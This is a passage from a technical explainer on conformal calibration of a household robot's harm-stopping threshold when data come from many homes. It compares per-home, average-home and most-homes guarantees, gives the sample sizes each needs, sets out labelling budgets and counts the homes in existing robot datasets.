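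Short batches also make the method cautious. Suppose all homes were identical and episodes were independent. At a miss rate of 10%, more than half of all batches of 40 would contain four or more misses. To keep 90% of batches at three or fewer, T has to bring the miss rate down to about 4%, whereas HCP's threshold for the same data would give about 8%. The manufacturer can reduce this caution by using each home's 36th smallest score instead of its 37th. This still satisfies the definition, because four misses in 40 is exactly 10%, and it would allow a miss rate of about 6%.

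HCP can be the stricter method when a few homes are far worse than the rest. A manufacturer that wants both guarantees can compute both thresholds and use the larger.

### Training on all homes but one

The split version uses some homes only for training and others only for calibration, which is wasteful when there are few. Duchi and colleagues also offer a jackknife-minmax version, in which every home serves both purposes:

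1. For each home, train a harm model on all the other homes, and use it to score the home's episodes.
2. Compute each home's threshold T_k from these scores, and take the quantile across homes as before to get T.
3. In a new home, score each action with all K models. Stop if the smallest of the K scores is at most T.

The robot therefore stops whenever any of the models would make it stop. For numerical predictions, the interval runs from T below the lowest of the K predictions to T above the highest. The method gives the full (α, δ) guarantee and, unlike the adapted jackknife+ of Lee and colleagues, works for classification.

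Its proof compares homes as in a tournament, treating the new home's episodes as if they were available too. For each pair of homes, it uses a model trained on all the other homes. Each home has K thresholds, one from each model that leaves it out. Home i beats home k if home i's lowest threshold is higher than home k's threshold under the model that leaves out both. A home is called strange if it beats at least (1 − δ)(K + 1) homes.

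The strange home with the smallest lowest threshold beats only homes whose lowest thresholds are smaller still, so none of those homes is strange. That leaves at most δ(K + 1) strange homes. Because the homes are exchangeable, the new one is strange with probability at most δ. Duchi and colleagues show that the robot can exceed the miss limit only in a strange home.

With few homes, the jackknife version benefits from training each model on nearly all the data and taking a quantile over more thresholds. With many homes, the split version has enough data and thresholds, while the jackknife version stops the robot if any one of its many models flags an action. The jackknife version would also require the manufacturer to train K models and the robot to run all of them before each action.

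Duchi and colleagues also tried a less cautious variant than taking the lowest and highest predictions. It adds each home's threshold to the prediction from that home's model, also subtracts it, and then takes quantiles of the results. The intervals were narrower, but they failed to reach the required coverage except when 1 − δ was large.

### Electrodes and camera traps

Duchi and colleagues tested both versions on data from 15 electrodes that measure dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Scientists had exposed each electrode to known concentrations and recorded the current at 1,000 voltages, with about 20,000 readings per electrode. The task was to predict the concentration, between 0 and 2,000 nanomolar, from the current. In each of 100 repetitions, Duchi and colleagues gave the methods data from five randomly chosen electrodes and tested them on the other ten.

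At α = 0.05, both versions covered at least the required share of electrodes, and the jackknife version gave narrower intervals. But the split version returned the whole range from 0 to 2,000 for every δ below 0.33. Splitting five electrodes into two groups leaves only two or three for calibration, and with two, the rule requires δ to be at least 1/3. The 20,000 readings per electrode could not make up for the small number of electrodes, because each electrode contributes only one threshold to the quantile across electrodes.

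The second dataset consists of wildlife photographs from camera traps, which are triggered by heat or motion. Sites differ in lighting, background, camera angle and the animals that pass. Duchi and colleagues dropped sites with 100 photographs or fewer, then species found at less than 5% of the remaining sites. This left 57 labels and 219 sites, with an average of 874 photographs each. In each of 20 repetitions, they gave the methods 50 random sites and tested on the other 169. They used an image classifier that others had trained on general photographs.

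Here the split version did better. When Duchi and colleagues varied δ at α = 0.05, the jackknife version was more conservative and listed more species per photograph. When they varied α at δ = 0.33, the jackknife version's lists were not much longer. The two experiments together support the expected pattern, but they differ in much more than the number of environments, so they do not show when the split version becomes preferable.

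The electrodes and sites were chosen at random, which makes them exchangeable by design. Valid coverage therefore shows that the procedures work as proved, but not that an electrode in a living brain will behave like those in the laboratory. The size of the prediction sets is more informative than coverage, because no theorem determines it in advance. For small δ the sets were large in both datasets, because T then depends on the few worst environments but applies to every environment. Rescaling the scores with a few labelled examples from the new environment can make the sets smaller.

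Duchi and colleagues also compared their methods with those of Lee and colleagues. Because the guarantees differ, they first matched the methods by finding, for each α, the largest δ at which the split version covered a larger share of all test examples than the competing method did. The split version then gave slightly larger sets than HCP on the camera-trap data, and jackknife-minmax gave slightly larger sets than the hierarchical jackknife+ on the electrode data. Coverage was similar in both comparisons.

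This outcome was almost inevitable for the split version and HCP, because both choose one cutoff on the same scale of scores, and two cutoffs with nearly the same coverage must be nearly equal. The comparison therefore doesn't show that either method is more efficient. A manufacturer has to choose between them by the guarantee it wants, and how much efficiency the stronger guarantee loses depends on how much homes differ.

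### Calibrating on pairs of episodes

Lee and colleagues use a different approach to limit the number of bad homes. Let M be the miss rate of T in a new home. HCP ensures that the average of M is at most α. Their second method, HCP², ensures that the average of M² is at most α², a guarantee they call second-moment coverage. Squaring gives more weight to high miss rates. If every home has a miss rate of 10%, the average of M² is 0.01. If half of the homes have a miss rate of 0% and half have 20%, the average of M is still 10%, but the average of M² is 0.02.

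Applying Markov's inequality to M² shows that the chance of a miss rate above cα is at most 1/c² instead of 1/c. For α = 0.1, the limits are as follows.

| Miss rate in a new home | Largest share of homes above it, HCP | Largest share of homes above it, HCP² |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 30% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 20% | 4% |

Nobody can observe M directly, but pairs of episodes reveal its square. Take two independent harmful actions from the same home. The robot misses both exactly when the smaller of their two scores is above T, and this happens with probability M × M = M². Calibrating on the smaller score of each pair therefore limits the average of M², just as calibrating on single scores limits the average of M:

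1. Keep the calibration homes that have at least two episodes, and write K₂ for their number.
2. In each of these homes, form every possible pair of episodes and record the smaller score of each pair.
3. Give each home a total weight of 1/(K₂ + 1), spread equally over its pairs, and put the remaining 1/(K₂ + 1) at infinity.
4. Set T to the 1 − α² quantile of this weighted distribution.

The weights can be computed without listing the pairs. In a home with N_k episodes, the i-th smallest score is the smaller one in N_k − i of the N_k(N_k − 1)/2 pairs, and that fraction is its weight within the home. The home's highest score gets no weight. For α = 0.1, T is a 99% quantile, so the threshold would always be infinite with the 50 homes of the running example.

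A simpler way to get the same bound is to run HCP at α² instead of α. M² is never larger than M, so if the average of M is at most α², the average of M² is too. Lee and colleagues compared this shortcut with HCP² in a simulation with 1,000 groups, half of them for calibration. Each group had two noisy outcomes for the same input. The target miss rate was 20%, so the squared target was 0.04. The noise was either the same for all inputs or much larger for some, and the score was either the prediction error or that error divided by an estimate of the local noise. The table gives the average miss rate, with the average squared miss rate in brackets.

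| Noise | Score | HCP at 20% | HCP² at 20% | HCP at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Plain error | 19.8% (0.039) | 19.8% (0.040) | 3.9% (0.002) |
| Constant | Rescaled error | 19.9% (0.040) | 19.7% (0.039) | 3.9% (0.002) |
| Varying | Plain error | 20.2% (0.111) | 10.1% (0.041) | 4.1% (0.007) |
| Varying | Rescaled error | 19.8% (0.041) | 19.2% (0.039) | 3.8% (0.002) |

In three of the four cases, HCP already had nearly equal miss rates for all inputs, and HCP² gave almost the same result despite its stronger guarantee. In the fourth case, varying noise with the plain error, HCP met its target on average, but its miss rate had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points across inputs. HCP² had to halve the average miss rate to meet the squared target, which made the intervals much wider. The shortcut was far too conservative in all four cases.

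Lee and colleagues found the same contrast in a chaotic system of equations that climate scientists use as a test case. Each of 800 calibration groups contained 50 runs from slightly different starting points, and the target miss rate was again 20%. For a short-range forecast, HCP² widened the average interval only from 1.49 to 1.58. For a forecast ten times as far ahead, HCP's average squared miss rate was 0.170, and HCP² widened the average interval from 10.4 to 22.0. This reduced the average squared miss rate to 0.048, which is above the squared target of 0.04 but close to it given the sampling error in a single trial.

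Lee and colleagues prove the guarantee only for repeated measurements, meaning several independent outcomes for exactly the same input. In a home, the inputs differ from one harmful action to the next. However, the proof requires only two independent draws from the group's distribution, so it should carry over to homes whose episodes are independent of one another. If misses tend to cluster, the robot misses both actions of a pair more often than M² would suggest, which makes the threshold stricter but leaves the bound valid. The guarantee does not cover homes that supply fewer than two episodes.

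In principle, triples of episodes would give a limit of 1/c³, and larger sets would tighten it further. Lee and colleagues consider this impractical unless the number of groups is massive. For α = 0.1, triples would require a 99.9% quantile across homes.

### Why no method can cover every particular home

All these guarantees leave some homes unprotected. A stronger one would fix the home first: in each particular home, the miss rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, where only the calibration data and the home's own episodes are random. Duchi and colleagues prove that, if homes vary enough, no useful method can guarantee this for every possible population of homes, even if the method may choose a different threshold for each home. Their proof extends an argument by Vovk about individual inputs, and it works by contradiction:

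1. Suppose a method has the guarantee and yet often returns prediction intervals of limited width in some collection of homes.
2. From this collection, pick a group of homes so rare that the calibration data probably include none of them. If the group makes up one home in 5,000, a sample of 50 homes contains none with a probability of 99%.
3. Imagine a second population that is identical to the first, except that the outcomes in the rare homes are spread evenly over an enormous range.
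4. The calibration data look the same in both populations unless they happen to include a rare home. The method must therefore return limited intervals for the rare homes almost as often in the second population as in the first.
5. In the second population, a limited interval misses nearly every outcome in those homes. If the method returns one there with a probability clearly above δ, it violates its guarantee.

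For a robot, the rare homes in the second population would be ones where the model rates every harmful action as safe.

The theorem applies when every sizeable collection of homes contains a group with a probability of at most ε/K, where K is the number of calibration homes. Every such collection then includes a home whose interval is infinitely wide with probability at least 1 − δ − 2√ε. For example, a group with a probability of 1 in 5,000 and 50 calibration homes give ε = 0.01, so for δ = 0.1 the interval is infinitely wide with probability at least 70%. If no single home has a positive probability, this lower bound rises to 90% for almost every home.

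Duchi and colleagues assume that homes are independent draws and that the outcome is a number without fixed limits. To simplify the proof, they also assume that intervals have the same width for all inputs within a home. The condition on rare groups matters more in practice. If all homes belonged to five common, standard designs, the calibration data would include every design and the argument would fail. Real homes are closer to being all different, because no two families have the same rooms, habits and clutter.

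A slightly weaker guarantee is not necessarily easier to provide. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, cite a result by Barber and colleagues on guarantees for every subset of cases above a certain size. For example, a manufacturer might want a miss rate of at most 10% in every possible group that accounts for at least 5% of harmful actions. A crude solution is to calibrate for an overall miss rate of 10% × 5% = 0.5%, so that even if all the misses fell in one such group, its miss rate would be at most 10%. Barber and colleagues show that no distribution-free method can do meaningfully better.

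### Guarantees for chosen types of home

The task becomes feasible once the manufacturer names the groups in advance. Duchi and colleagues combine their per-home thresholds with the quantile regression of Gibbs and colleagues, using homes instead of episodes as the data points:

1. Describe each home by features that will also be available for a new customer, such as whether it has a toddler, a dog or stairs.
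2. Compute the threshold T_k for each calibration home.
3. Run the regression on these thresholds at level δ, with the new home included, and use the resulting cutoff as the new home's T.

With yes-or-no features, the most-homes guarantee holds for every type of home. Among new homes with toddlers, the miss rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, and the same holds for homes with dogs and homes with stairs. The types may overlap. If they don't, the procedure takes the quantile across homes separately for each type. If 20 of the 50 calibration homes have toddlers and δ = 0.1, T for a new home with a toddler is the 19th smallest of those 20 homes' thresholds. If only eight had toddlers, T would be infinite for such homes, no matter how many episodes each of the eight supplied.

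A feature can also be a number, such as the number of residents in a home. The bound then also holds with homes weighted by residents, so on average at most a share δ of the people in new homes live where the robot exceeds its miss limit. A manufacturer might prefer this version, since a bad threshold affects more people in a home of six than in a home of two.

Like any group guarantee, this one holds only on average across the group. Among homes with toddlers, the tenth that are allowed to exceed the limit could all have open fireplaces, and the manufacturer would find this out only by making fireplaces a feature. Each additional type of home needs its own calibration homes.

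Lee and Ren draw types at random instead of choosing a fixed list. In one version of their method, each type is a neighbourhood, meaning all cases that resemble a randomly chosen one. The method assigns two calibration examples to each of many random neighbourhoods and, as in HCP², measures how often the threshold misses both. Without these artificial pairs, only the average miss rate could be estimated from data with one outcome per input. For α = 0.1, the chance that a random neighbourhood has a miss rate of 20% or more is at most 25%. With three examples per neighbourhood, this limit falls to 12.5%. Both limits are exact only up to a normalising factor that the method estimates from training data.

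Lee and Ren assume independent examples, so their bound does not apply to the 2,000 pooled episodes. A manufacturer could instead draw one episode from each of many homes and define neighbourhoods by features of the home, such as its size and its residents' ages. The bound would then apply to the average miss rate among homes similar to a randomly chosen one. That average is closer to what a particular family wants to know than the average over all homes, but this approach would use only one episode from each home.

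## How many homes and how many episodes each guarantee needs

Each of these guarantees needs a minimum amount of data to give a finite threshold. This minimum is counted in episodes for a known home and mainly in homes for a new one.

### The minimum for a finite threshold

A known home needs at least 1/α − 1 episodes of its own, as in ordinary calibration. HCP needs at least 1/α − 1 homes, because with K homes it puts a weight of 1/(K + 1) at infinity, and this weight must not exceed α. For α = 0.1, HCP needs nine homes with at least one episode each, and collecting more episodes per home does not reduce that number.

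The most-homes method of Duchi and colleagues needs enough episodes in each home and enough homes. A home's own threshold T_k is finite if the home has at least 1/α − 1 episodes, and the quantile T across homes exists if the number of homes K is at least 1/δ − 1. T can still be finite if up to floor(δ(K + 1)) − 1 homes have too few episodes. For δ = 0.1, that allows four such homes out of 50, but none out of nine.

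| Guarantee | What the manufacturer needs | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each known home | Episodes in every home | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| Average new home, HCP | Homes with at least one episode | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| Average new home of each of five types | Homes with at least one episode | 45 | 95 | 495 |
| Average squared miss rate, HCP² | Homes with at least two episodes | 99 | 399 | 9,999 |
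| Most new homes, δ = 0.1 | Homes × episodes per home | 9 × 9 | 9 × 19 | 9 × 99 |
| Most new homes, δ = 0.05 | Homes × episodes per home | 19 × 9 | 19 × 19 | 19 × 99 |
| Most new homes, δ = 0.01 | Homes × episodes per home | 99 × 9 | 99 × 19 | 99 × 99 |
| Most new homes of each of five types, δ = 0.1 | Homes × episodes per home | 45 × 9 | 45 × 19 | 45 × 99 |

The 50 homes with 40 episodes each meet every requirement for α = 0.1 except those for HCP² and for δ = 0.01. For α = 0.05, they also fall short of the 95 homes needed in total for an average-home guarantee in each of five types. For α = 0.01, they meet none of the requirements.

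The rows for five types assume that the types do not overlap and that the manufacturer recruits equal numbers of each. If it recruits homes at random, the rarest type determines the total. When 5% of homes belong to a type, the manufacturer must recruit 180 homes on average to find nine of that type, and about 260 to be 90% sure of finding nine. If types overlap and the manufacturer calibrates each one separately, a home with a toddler and a dog counts towards both, which reduces the total. For a user group spread over several homes, counting homes is safer than counting episodes.

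The formula for T_k, not the guarantee, sets the minimum number of episodes in the most-homes rows. A manufacturer with five episodes per home could set each T_k to the home's highest score. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot would then miss none of the five harmful actions in a new home's batch, which satisfies the definition. But a batch with no misses is weak evidence of a low long-run miss rate, since a home with a miss rate of 20% has a 33% chance of no misses in five. With one episode per home, the most-homes guarantee is the average-home guarantee with δ in place of α.

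Some of the earlier methods need more homes. Dunn and colleagues state their conditions for two-sided prediction intervals, which split α between a lower and an upper limit. Drawing one observation per group then requires 2/α − 1 groups, and double conformal requires 4/α − 1 groups with 4/α − 1 observations each. For α = 0.1, that is 19 groups for the first method and 39 groups of 39 observations for the second. A robot's threshold has only one side, so the first method requires nine homes, and double conformal requires 19 homes with 19 episodes each.

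With the minimum number of homes, HCP sets T to the highest score in the whole calibration set, so the robot stops very often. Suppose the manufacturer has c times the minimum. The share of the homes' weight that may lie above T is then

α − (1 − α)/K = α(1 − 1/c).

With twice the minimum number of homes, the threshold can use half of the permitted misses, and with ten times the minimum it can use 90% of them. For α = 0.1, those numbers are 18 and 90. The running example has 5.6 times the minimum and can use 82%.

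### Why a better method cannot manage with fewer homes

HCP needs 1/α − 1 homes, and a short derivation shows that any method faces a similar limit if it makes no assumptions about the population of homes. Scores in the running example never exceed 1, so a threshold of 1 is as trivial as an infinite one. The derivation starts with a method that returns a threshold below 1 whenever all the calibration homes are ordinary.

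1. Suppose a share p of homes are dangerous, meaning that the model gives every harmful action there a harm probability of zero. Each of these actions has a score of 1. Nothing visible in advance distinguishes the dangerous homes from the others.
2. The manufacturer draws K homes independently. With probability (1 − p)^K, all of them are ordinary and T is below 1.
3. The new home is dangerous with probability p, whatever the calibration homes were. If T is below 1, the robot then misses every harmful action there.
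4. The chance of a miss is therefore at least p(1 − p)^K.

The derivative of this expression is (1 − p)^(K−1) · (1 − (K + 1)p), which is zero at p = 1/(K + 1). At that frequency, the chance of a miss is at least

(1/(K + 1)) · (K/(K + 1))^K ≥ 1/(e(K + 1)),

because the second factor falls towards 1/e, about 0.37, as K grows. With 50 homes, the worst frequency is one home in 51. The calibration set contains no dangerous home with probability 37.2%, and the chance of a miss is 0.73%. The approximation 1/(51e) gives 0.72%. No method of this kind can therefore guarantee α = 0.005 with 50 homes.

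By this bound, any method needs at least 4 homes for α = 0.1, 7 for α = 0.05 and 37 for α = 0.01. HCP needs 9, 19 and 99, roughly e times as many. The gap between the bound and HCP's requirement arises because the example has only two kinds of home, and a population with many degrees of danger closes it.

Suppose there are M equally common kinds of home, and all harmful actions in homes of one kind have the same score. We can choose these scores in order, starting with the mildest kind, so that each new score is above every threshold the method would return for K calibration homes of milder kinds. If the method never returns a trivial threshold, this is always possible, because there are finitely many such calibration sets and each gives a threshold below 1. The robot then misses whenever the new home is of a worse kind than all K calibration homes. As M grows, ties become rare, and by symmetry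 the probability of such a miss approaches 1/(K + 1). A method that always returns a nontrivial threshold can therefore guarantee α only if 1/(K + 1) ≤ α, which is HCP's condition.

With nine homes and two possible kinds of home, the chance of a miss is at least 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 3.9%. With 100 equally common kinds, it is at least 9.5%. This lower bound approaches 10%, the α that HCP guarantees with nine homes, as the number of kinds grows.

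The same population also gives the minimum K for the most-homes guarantee. Each home's miss rate is either 0% or 100%, so the share of new homes over the limit can also come arbitrarily close to 1/(K + 1). Keeping that share to at most δ therefore requires K to be at least 1/δ − 1.

A manufacturer can avoid the limit only by making assumptions about homes or by sometimes accepting a trivial threshold. With five homes, for example, it could set the threshold at the highest score with probability 60% and otherwise have the robot stop on everything. The chance of a miss would be at most 0.6 × 1/6 = 10%, but 40% of manufacturers using this method would ship a useless robot.

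### How much 40 episodes from one home are worth

Once there are enough homes, more episodes from each home make the threshold more precise, but only up to a limit, which follows from the variance of an average.

Fix a cutoff, and count each harmful action as 1 if the robot misses it and 0 otherwise. If the miss rate is α, this number has variance v = α(1 − α). Let ρ be the correlation between two such numbers from the same home, and suppose that different homes are independent. The average of N episodes from one home then has variance

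(Nv + N(N − 1)ρv)/N² = v(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N,

and averaging over K homes divides this by K. An average of n independent episodes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of episodes:

n_eff = KN/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The denominator is the factor that Noonan proved for the variance of coverage. For 50 homes with 40 episodes each and ρ = 0.2, it is 8.8, so the 2,000 episodes are equivalent to about 227 independent ones. As the number of episodes per home (N) grows, n_eff approaches K/ρ, which is 250 here, so the 2,000 episodes already give 91% of the largest effective sample size that these 50 homes can provide.

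| Episodes per home | Effective number from 50 homes | Homes needed for 2,000 episodes | Effective number from those 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 139 | 400 | 1,111 |
| 10 | 179 | 200 | 714 |
| 20 | 208 | 100 | 417 |
| 40 | 227 | 50 | 227 |
| 100 | 240 | 20 | 96 |

If episodes within each home are independent draws from that home's own distribution, the correlation ρ equals σ²/(α(1 − α)), where σ is the standard deviation of the miss rate across homes. At α = 0.1, a correlation of 0.2 means that miss rates average 10% across homes, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. In the earlier example with a miss rate of 5% in nine homes and 55% in the tenth, ρ is 0.25.

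When homes supply different numbers of episodes and each home counts equally, N in the formula becomes the harmonic mean of those numbers, which depends mostly on the homes with few episodes. If 50 homes supply 20 episodes each, the effective number at ρ = 0.2 is 208. If one of these households then labels another 1,000 episodes, the effective number rises to 209.

The minimum number of homes still applies when the effective number of episodes is large. Five homes with 1,000 episodes each and a correlation of 0.01 are worth 455 independent episodes, yet HCP returns an infinite threshold for them at α = 0.1. The effective number measures how precisely the data estimate a typical miss rate, but five homes are too few to show whether one home in ten is dangerous.

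### Splitting a labelling budget

If homes cost nothing to enter, the best plan would be to take one episode from each of as many homes as possible. In practice the manufacturer has to recruit the family, deliver a robot and set it up. Let a be this cost per home and b the cost of each episode. A budget B pays for K = B/(a + bN) homes, so

n_eff = B / ((a + bN)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)).

Multiplying out the denominator gives two terms that depend on N. One is bρN, which grows with N, and the other is a(1 − ρ)/N, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of episodes per home is

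N = √((a/b) · (1 − ρ)/ρ).

The budget does not appear in this formula. A larger budget should pay for more homes, with the same number of episodes in each.

Suppose it costs $500 to enter a home and $20 to obtain an episode. The second figure is plausible if 1% of actions are harmful, because reviewers then look at 100 actions, at 20 cents each, to find one harmful action. For ρ = 0.2, the best N is √(25 × 4) = 10. The 50 homes with 40 episodes each cost $65,000, and the same money could pay for any of these plans:

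| Episodes per home | Cost per home | Homes | Effective number of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $520 | 125 | 125 |
| 5 | $600 | 108 | 300 |
| 10 | $700 | 92 | 329 |
| 20 | $900 | 72 | 300 |
| 40 | $1,300 | 50 | 227 |
| 99 | $2,480 | 26 | 125 |

Ten episodes per home give 45% more information than 40 for the same money. The exact number matters little, since five or 20 would give only about 9% less information than ten. This helps because the best number depends on ρ, which the manufacturer does not know before it has data. It would be 22 if ρ were 0.05 and five if ρ were 0.5.

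The chosen guarantee may require a different plan. HCP at α = 0.01 needs 99 homes, and the budget covers seven episodes in each. The most-homes guarantee at α = δ = 0.1 needs nine episodes per home, so the plan with ten meets it. At α = 0.05 it needs 19 episodes per home, so the plan with 72 homes suits it better. Reducing δ to 0.01 at α = 0.1 requires 99 homes with nine episodes each, which costs $67,320, slightly more than the budget.

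For a guarantee in each known home, every customer's home needs its own nine episodes for α = 0.1, or 99 for α = 0.01. At these prices, that is $180 or $1,980 per home. There is no entry cost because the robot is already there, but the total cost grows with every robot sold.

### The cost of confidence in one calibration set

All the minimums in the table of requirements allow for an unlucky calibration set only on average. A manufacturer that wants to be confident about the one threshold it ships needs more data. Suppose T is the highest of n independent scores. The miss rate of T exceeds α only if all n scores fall below the cutoff that exactly a share α of the population exceeds, which happens with probability (1 − α)^n. To keep this probability at or below η, the manufacturer needs

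n ≥ ln(1/η)/ln(1/(1 − α)).

| Confidence in the threshold | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over calibration sets | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| 90% (η = 0.1) | 22 | 45 | 230 |
| 95% (η = 0.05) | 29 | 59 | 299 |

The numbers refer to independent episodes for a known home and to independent homes for an average new home. For an average new home, the manufacturer can set T to the highest score from all episodes in all the homes. The bound still holds because this score is at least as high as the highest score in a sample of one episode per home. For a guarantee that covers most new homes, the numbers also refer to independent homes, but with δ in place of α. Confidence of 90% therefore requires about 2.3 times the minimum number of homes, and confidence of 95% requires about three times the minimum.

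*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a correction of this kind to a robot that has to keep a safe distance from people, cars and trees. It uses a confidence of 90% and calibrates on 50 simulated outdoor environments, with one score for each, the largest error in the robot's map. At α = 0.1, the ordinary rule for 50 scores selects the 46th smallest, and a strict version of the correction selects the 49th. At α = 0.05, the ordinary rule selects the 49th, and the strict correction selects the 50th, which is the highest score.

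In a test on 61 new simulated environments, the prediction sets contained every true label in 90.2% of the environments at the 90% target and in 93.4% at the 95% target. The 1.6-point shortfall at the 95% target is within the sampling error of about three percentage points.

Sundarsingh and colleagues also drove a real robot with targets of 90%, 95% and 99%, using the same calibration data. Its path was 24.4 metres long at the 90% target and 25.8 metres at 99%. The 99% setting made the robot more cautious but did not provide a 99% guarantee, because the data covered only 50 environments. A finite threshold at 99% requires 99 environments under the ordinary rule and 230 with the correction.

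### How many homes robot developers have

Developers often describe household data by hours, tasks or attempts, none of which determines K. *π0.5* (2025), which presents a control model for mobile robots, reports about 400 hours of mobile manipulation data and tests its model in homes outside the training set. *RDT2* (2026) reports in-home recordings of more than 50 tasks and 1,000 objects. Varied objects may help a model generalise, but they do not add calibration homes.

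*Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) has a real-robot dataset of 32,518 trajectories (531.7 hours) from only four household settings: a folding station, a washer, a sofa and a laundry basket. Even if each setting were a separate home, the dataset could support an average-home guarantee only for α of 20% or more. At ρ = 0.2, its effective number of episodes could never exceed 20.

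Larger collections often rely on recordings of people. *OSCAR* (2026) combines several datasets to train a model that predicts the results of robot actions. One of them is EPIC-Kitchens, which has video from 45 home kitchens in four cities. *OSCAR* explains that one person with a head-mounted camera can record in many homes because there is no robot rig to move. It also includes DROID, a robot dataset from 564 real-world scenes, though a scene is not necessarily a separate home. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that Sunday, a company developing a home robot called Memo, has about 10 million household routines from more than 500 homes, recorded by people wearing sensor gloves. With 500 homes and ρ = 0.2, even 10 million episodes would be equivalent to at most 2,500 independent ones.

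Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, pays people to film everyday tasks. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, every 1,000 hours of video include 116 unique environments, some of them workplaces. People upload 1,000 hours in a little over half an hour. Figure's *Project Go-Big* also mentions a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 residential units, but that is the number of homes Figure might gain access to, not the number recorded.

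These recordings can help train a robot, but they cannot calibrate its stopping threshold, because calibration needs harmful actions that the robot itself attempted and the harm probabilities its model predicted for them. Tests and deployments of robots in homes are therefore a better comparison. Figure tested its control model Helix 2.5 in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the company had kept all of them out of training. Леви's article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports 237 successes in 420 attempts at tidying toys, folding towels and making beds.

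The 420 attempts average 14 per home, and at ρ = 0.2 they provide about as much information as 117 independent attempts. Most failures to fold a towel harm nobody, but even counting all 183 failures as harmful actions would give only about six per home. Thirty homes would be enough for HCP at α = 0.05, but many of them would have too few episodes for a per-home threshold at α = 0.1.

| Source of data | Separate places | Smallest α for an average new home |
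|---|---|---|
| Bimanual household dataset, robot | 4 household settings | 20% |
| Helix 2.5 test, robot | 30 homes | 3.2% |
| EPIC-Kitchens, people | 45 home kitchens | 2.2% |
| Memo beta programme, robot, planned | 50 homes | 2.0% |
| Sunday's glove recordings, people | More than 500 homes | 0.2% |
| DROID, robot | 564 scenes | 0.2%, if every scene were a separate home |
| NEO first-year orders, robot, planned | Up to 10,000 homes | 0.01% |

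The last column, 1/(K + 1), shows what K places would allow if each one supplied a suitable episode. This is hypothetical for the recordings of people.

Clustering by home also makes measured success rates less precise. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that Memo succeeded in 99.1% of 785 attempts to fold laundry in unseen homes, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. That figure matches 785 independent attempts. If the attempts came from 20 homes, for example, and ρ were 0.2, the standard error would be about one percentage point.

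Planned deployments could supply many more homes. Mugglehead, a news site, reports that 50 families will receive Memo in late 2026, the same number as in the running example. Fifty homes would be enough for an average-home guarantee at α = 0.05 but not at α = 0.01. 1X (2026) says it sold more than 10,000 of its NEO home robots within five days of launch. The company was still planning deliveries to customers in October 2026, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

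With that many customers, reviewing the robots' actions would become the main expense. One harmful action from each of 99 homes is enough for HCP at α = 0.01. If 1% of actions are harmful, finding those 99 requires reviewing about 9,900 actions. Giving each of 10,000 homes its own threshold at the same α would require reviewing about 99 million.

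## Using the first labelled episodes from a new home

Once the robot is in a new home, the family can start labelling its actions. At α = 0.1, the home needs nine labelled harmful actions to set its own threshold, but even five give some idea of how well the model recognises danger there. HCP doesn't use these labels. It sets one threshold for all new homes in advance, so the robot stops more often than it needs to in a home where the model works well.

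### Why HCP cannot simply include them

If we add the new home to the 50 calibration homes and run HCP again, HCP's proof no longer applies and the bound may fail. The proof requires the homes' lists of episodes to be exchangeable, including their lengths, but Mallick and colleagues point out that the new home's number of labels comes from a different process. The calibration homes have 40 episodes each because the manufacturer set a quota, while the new home has five because the manufacturer chose to recalibrate at that point.

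The difficulty would not arise if the new home's list had a known final length. If the family were certain to label 40 harmful actions, each of the five known scores would get its usual weight of 1/(51 × 40), and the weight of the other 35 would stay at infinity. Mallick and colleagues prove that this version keeps HCP's guarantee. Usually, though, nobody knows when the family will stop labelling.

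### Borrowing a length from another home

Mallick and colleagues propose generalised HCP (GHCP), which gives the new home a length taken from a calibration home. The number of labelled episodes from the new home is o, and h is half of o, rounded down.

1. Select the calibration homes with more than o episodes, and write R for their number. The remaining homes can help to train the model.
2. Draw one of the R homes at random. Assign its number of episodes, N, to the new home, and drop the drawn home from calibration. This leaves R − 1 calibration homes and the new one.
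3. In each of these R homes, use the first h episodes to adapt the score to the home, following the same rule everywhere.
4. Give each home a total weight of 1/R, spread equally over its other episodes. The new home has o − h such episodes with known scores. The N − o episodes that it does not have yet put their weight, (N − o)/(R(N − h)), at infinity.
5. Set T to the 1 − α quantile of the weighted scores, as in HCP.

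With 50 homes of 40 episodes each and o = 5, h is 2. The 49 remaining calibration homes supply 38 scores each, the new home supplies three, and another 35 scores are set to infinity. All 1,900 scores have equal weight, so T is the 1,710th smallest when α = 0.1.

For the robot, adapting the score could mean subtracting the average of a home's first h scores from its later ones. The robot then stops if s is at most T plus that average, so homes where the model recognises danger easily get lower thresholds. (Subtracting a constant achieves nothing when a home has its own T, but here all homes share one.)

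If homes have different numbers of episodes, T depends partly on which one the draw picks. Mallick and colleagues also offer a version that averages over all possible draws, but it must use the 1 − α/2 quantile to keep the guarantee and does not allow step 3.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem bounds the probability that the new home's next harmful action is a miss by α. If no two scores are equal, the probability is also at least

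α − (1/R)(1 + (N − o)/(N − h)),

where N is now the largest number of episodes in any selected home. In the example, it lies between 6.2% and 10%. This is still an average-home guarantee. The threshold responds to the five labels, but the bound averages over all the homes that might have supplied them.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The homes, each with its own distribution of episodes, are exchangeable.
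- The numbers of episodes are exchangeable and independent of what the homes are like.
- Within a home, episodes are independent draws from that home's distribution.

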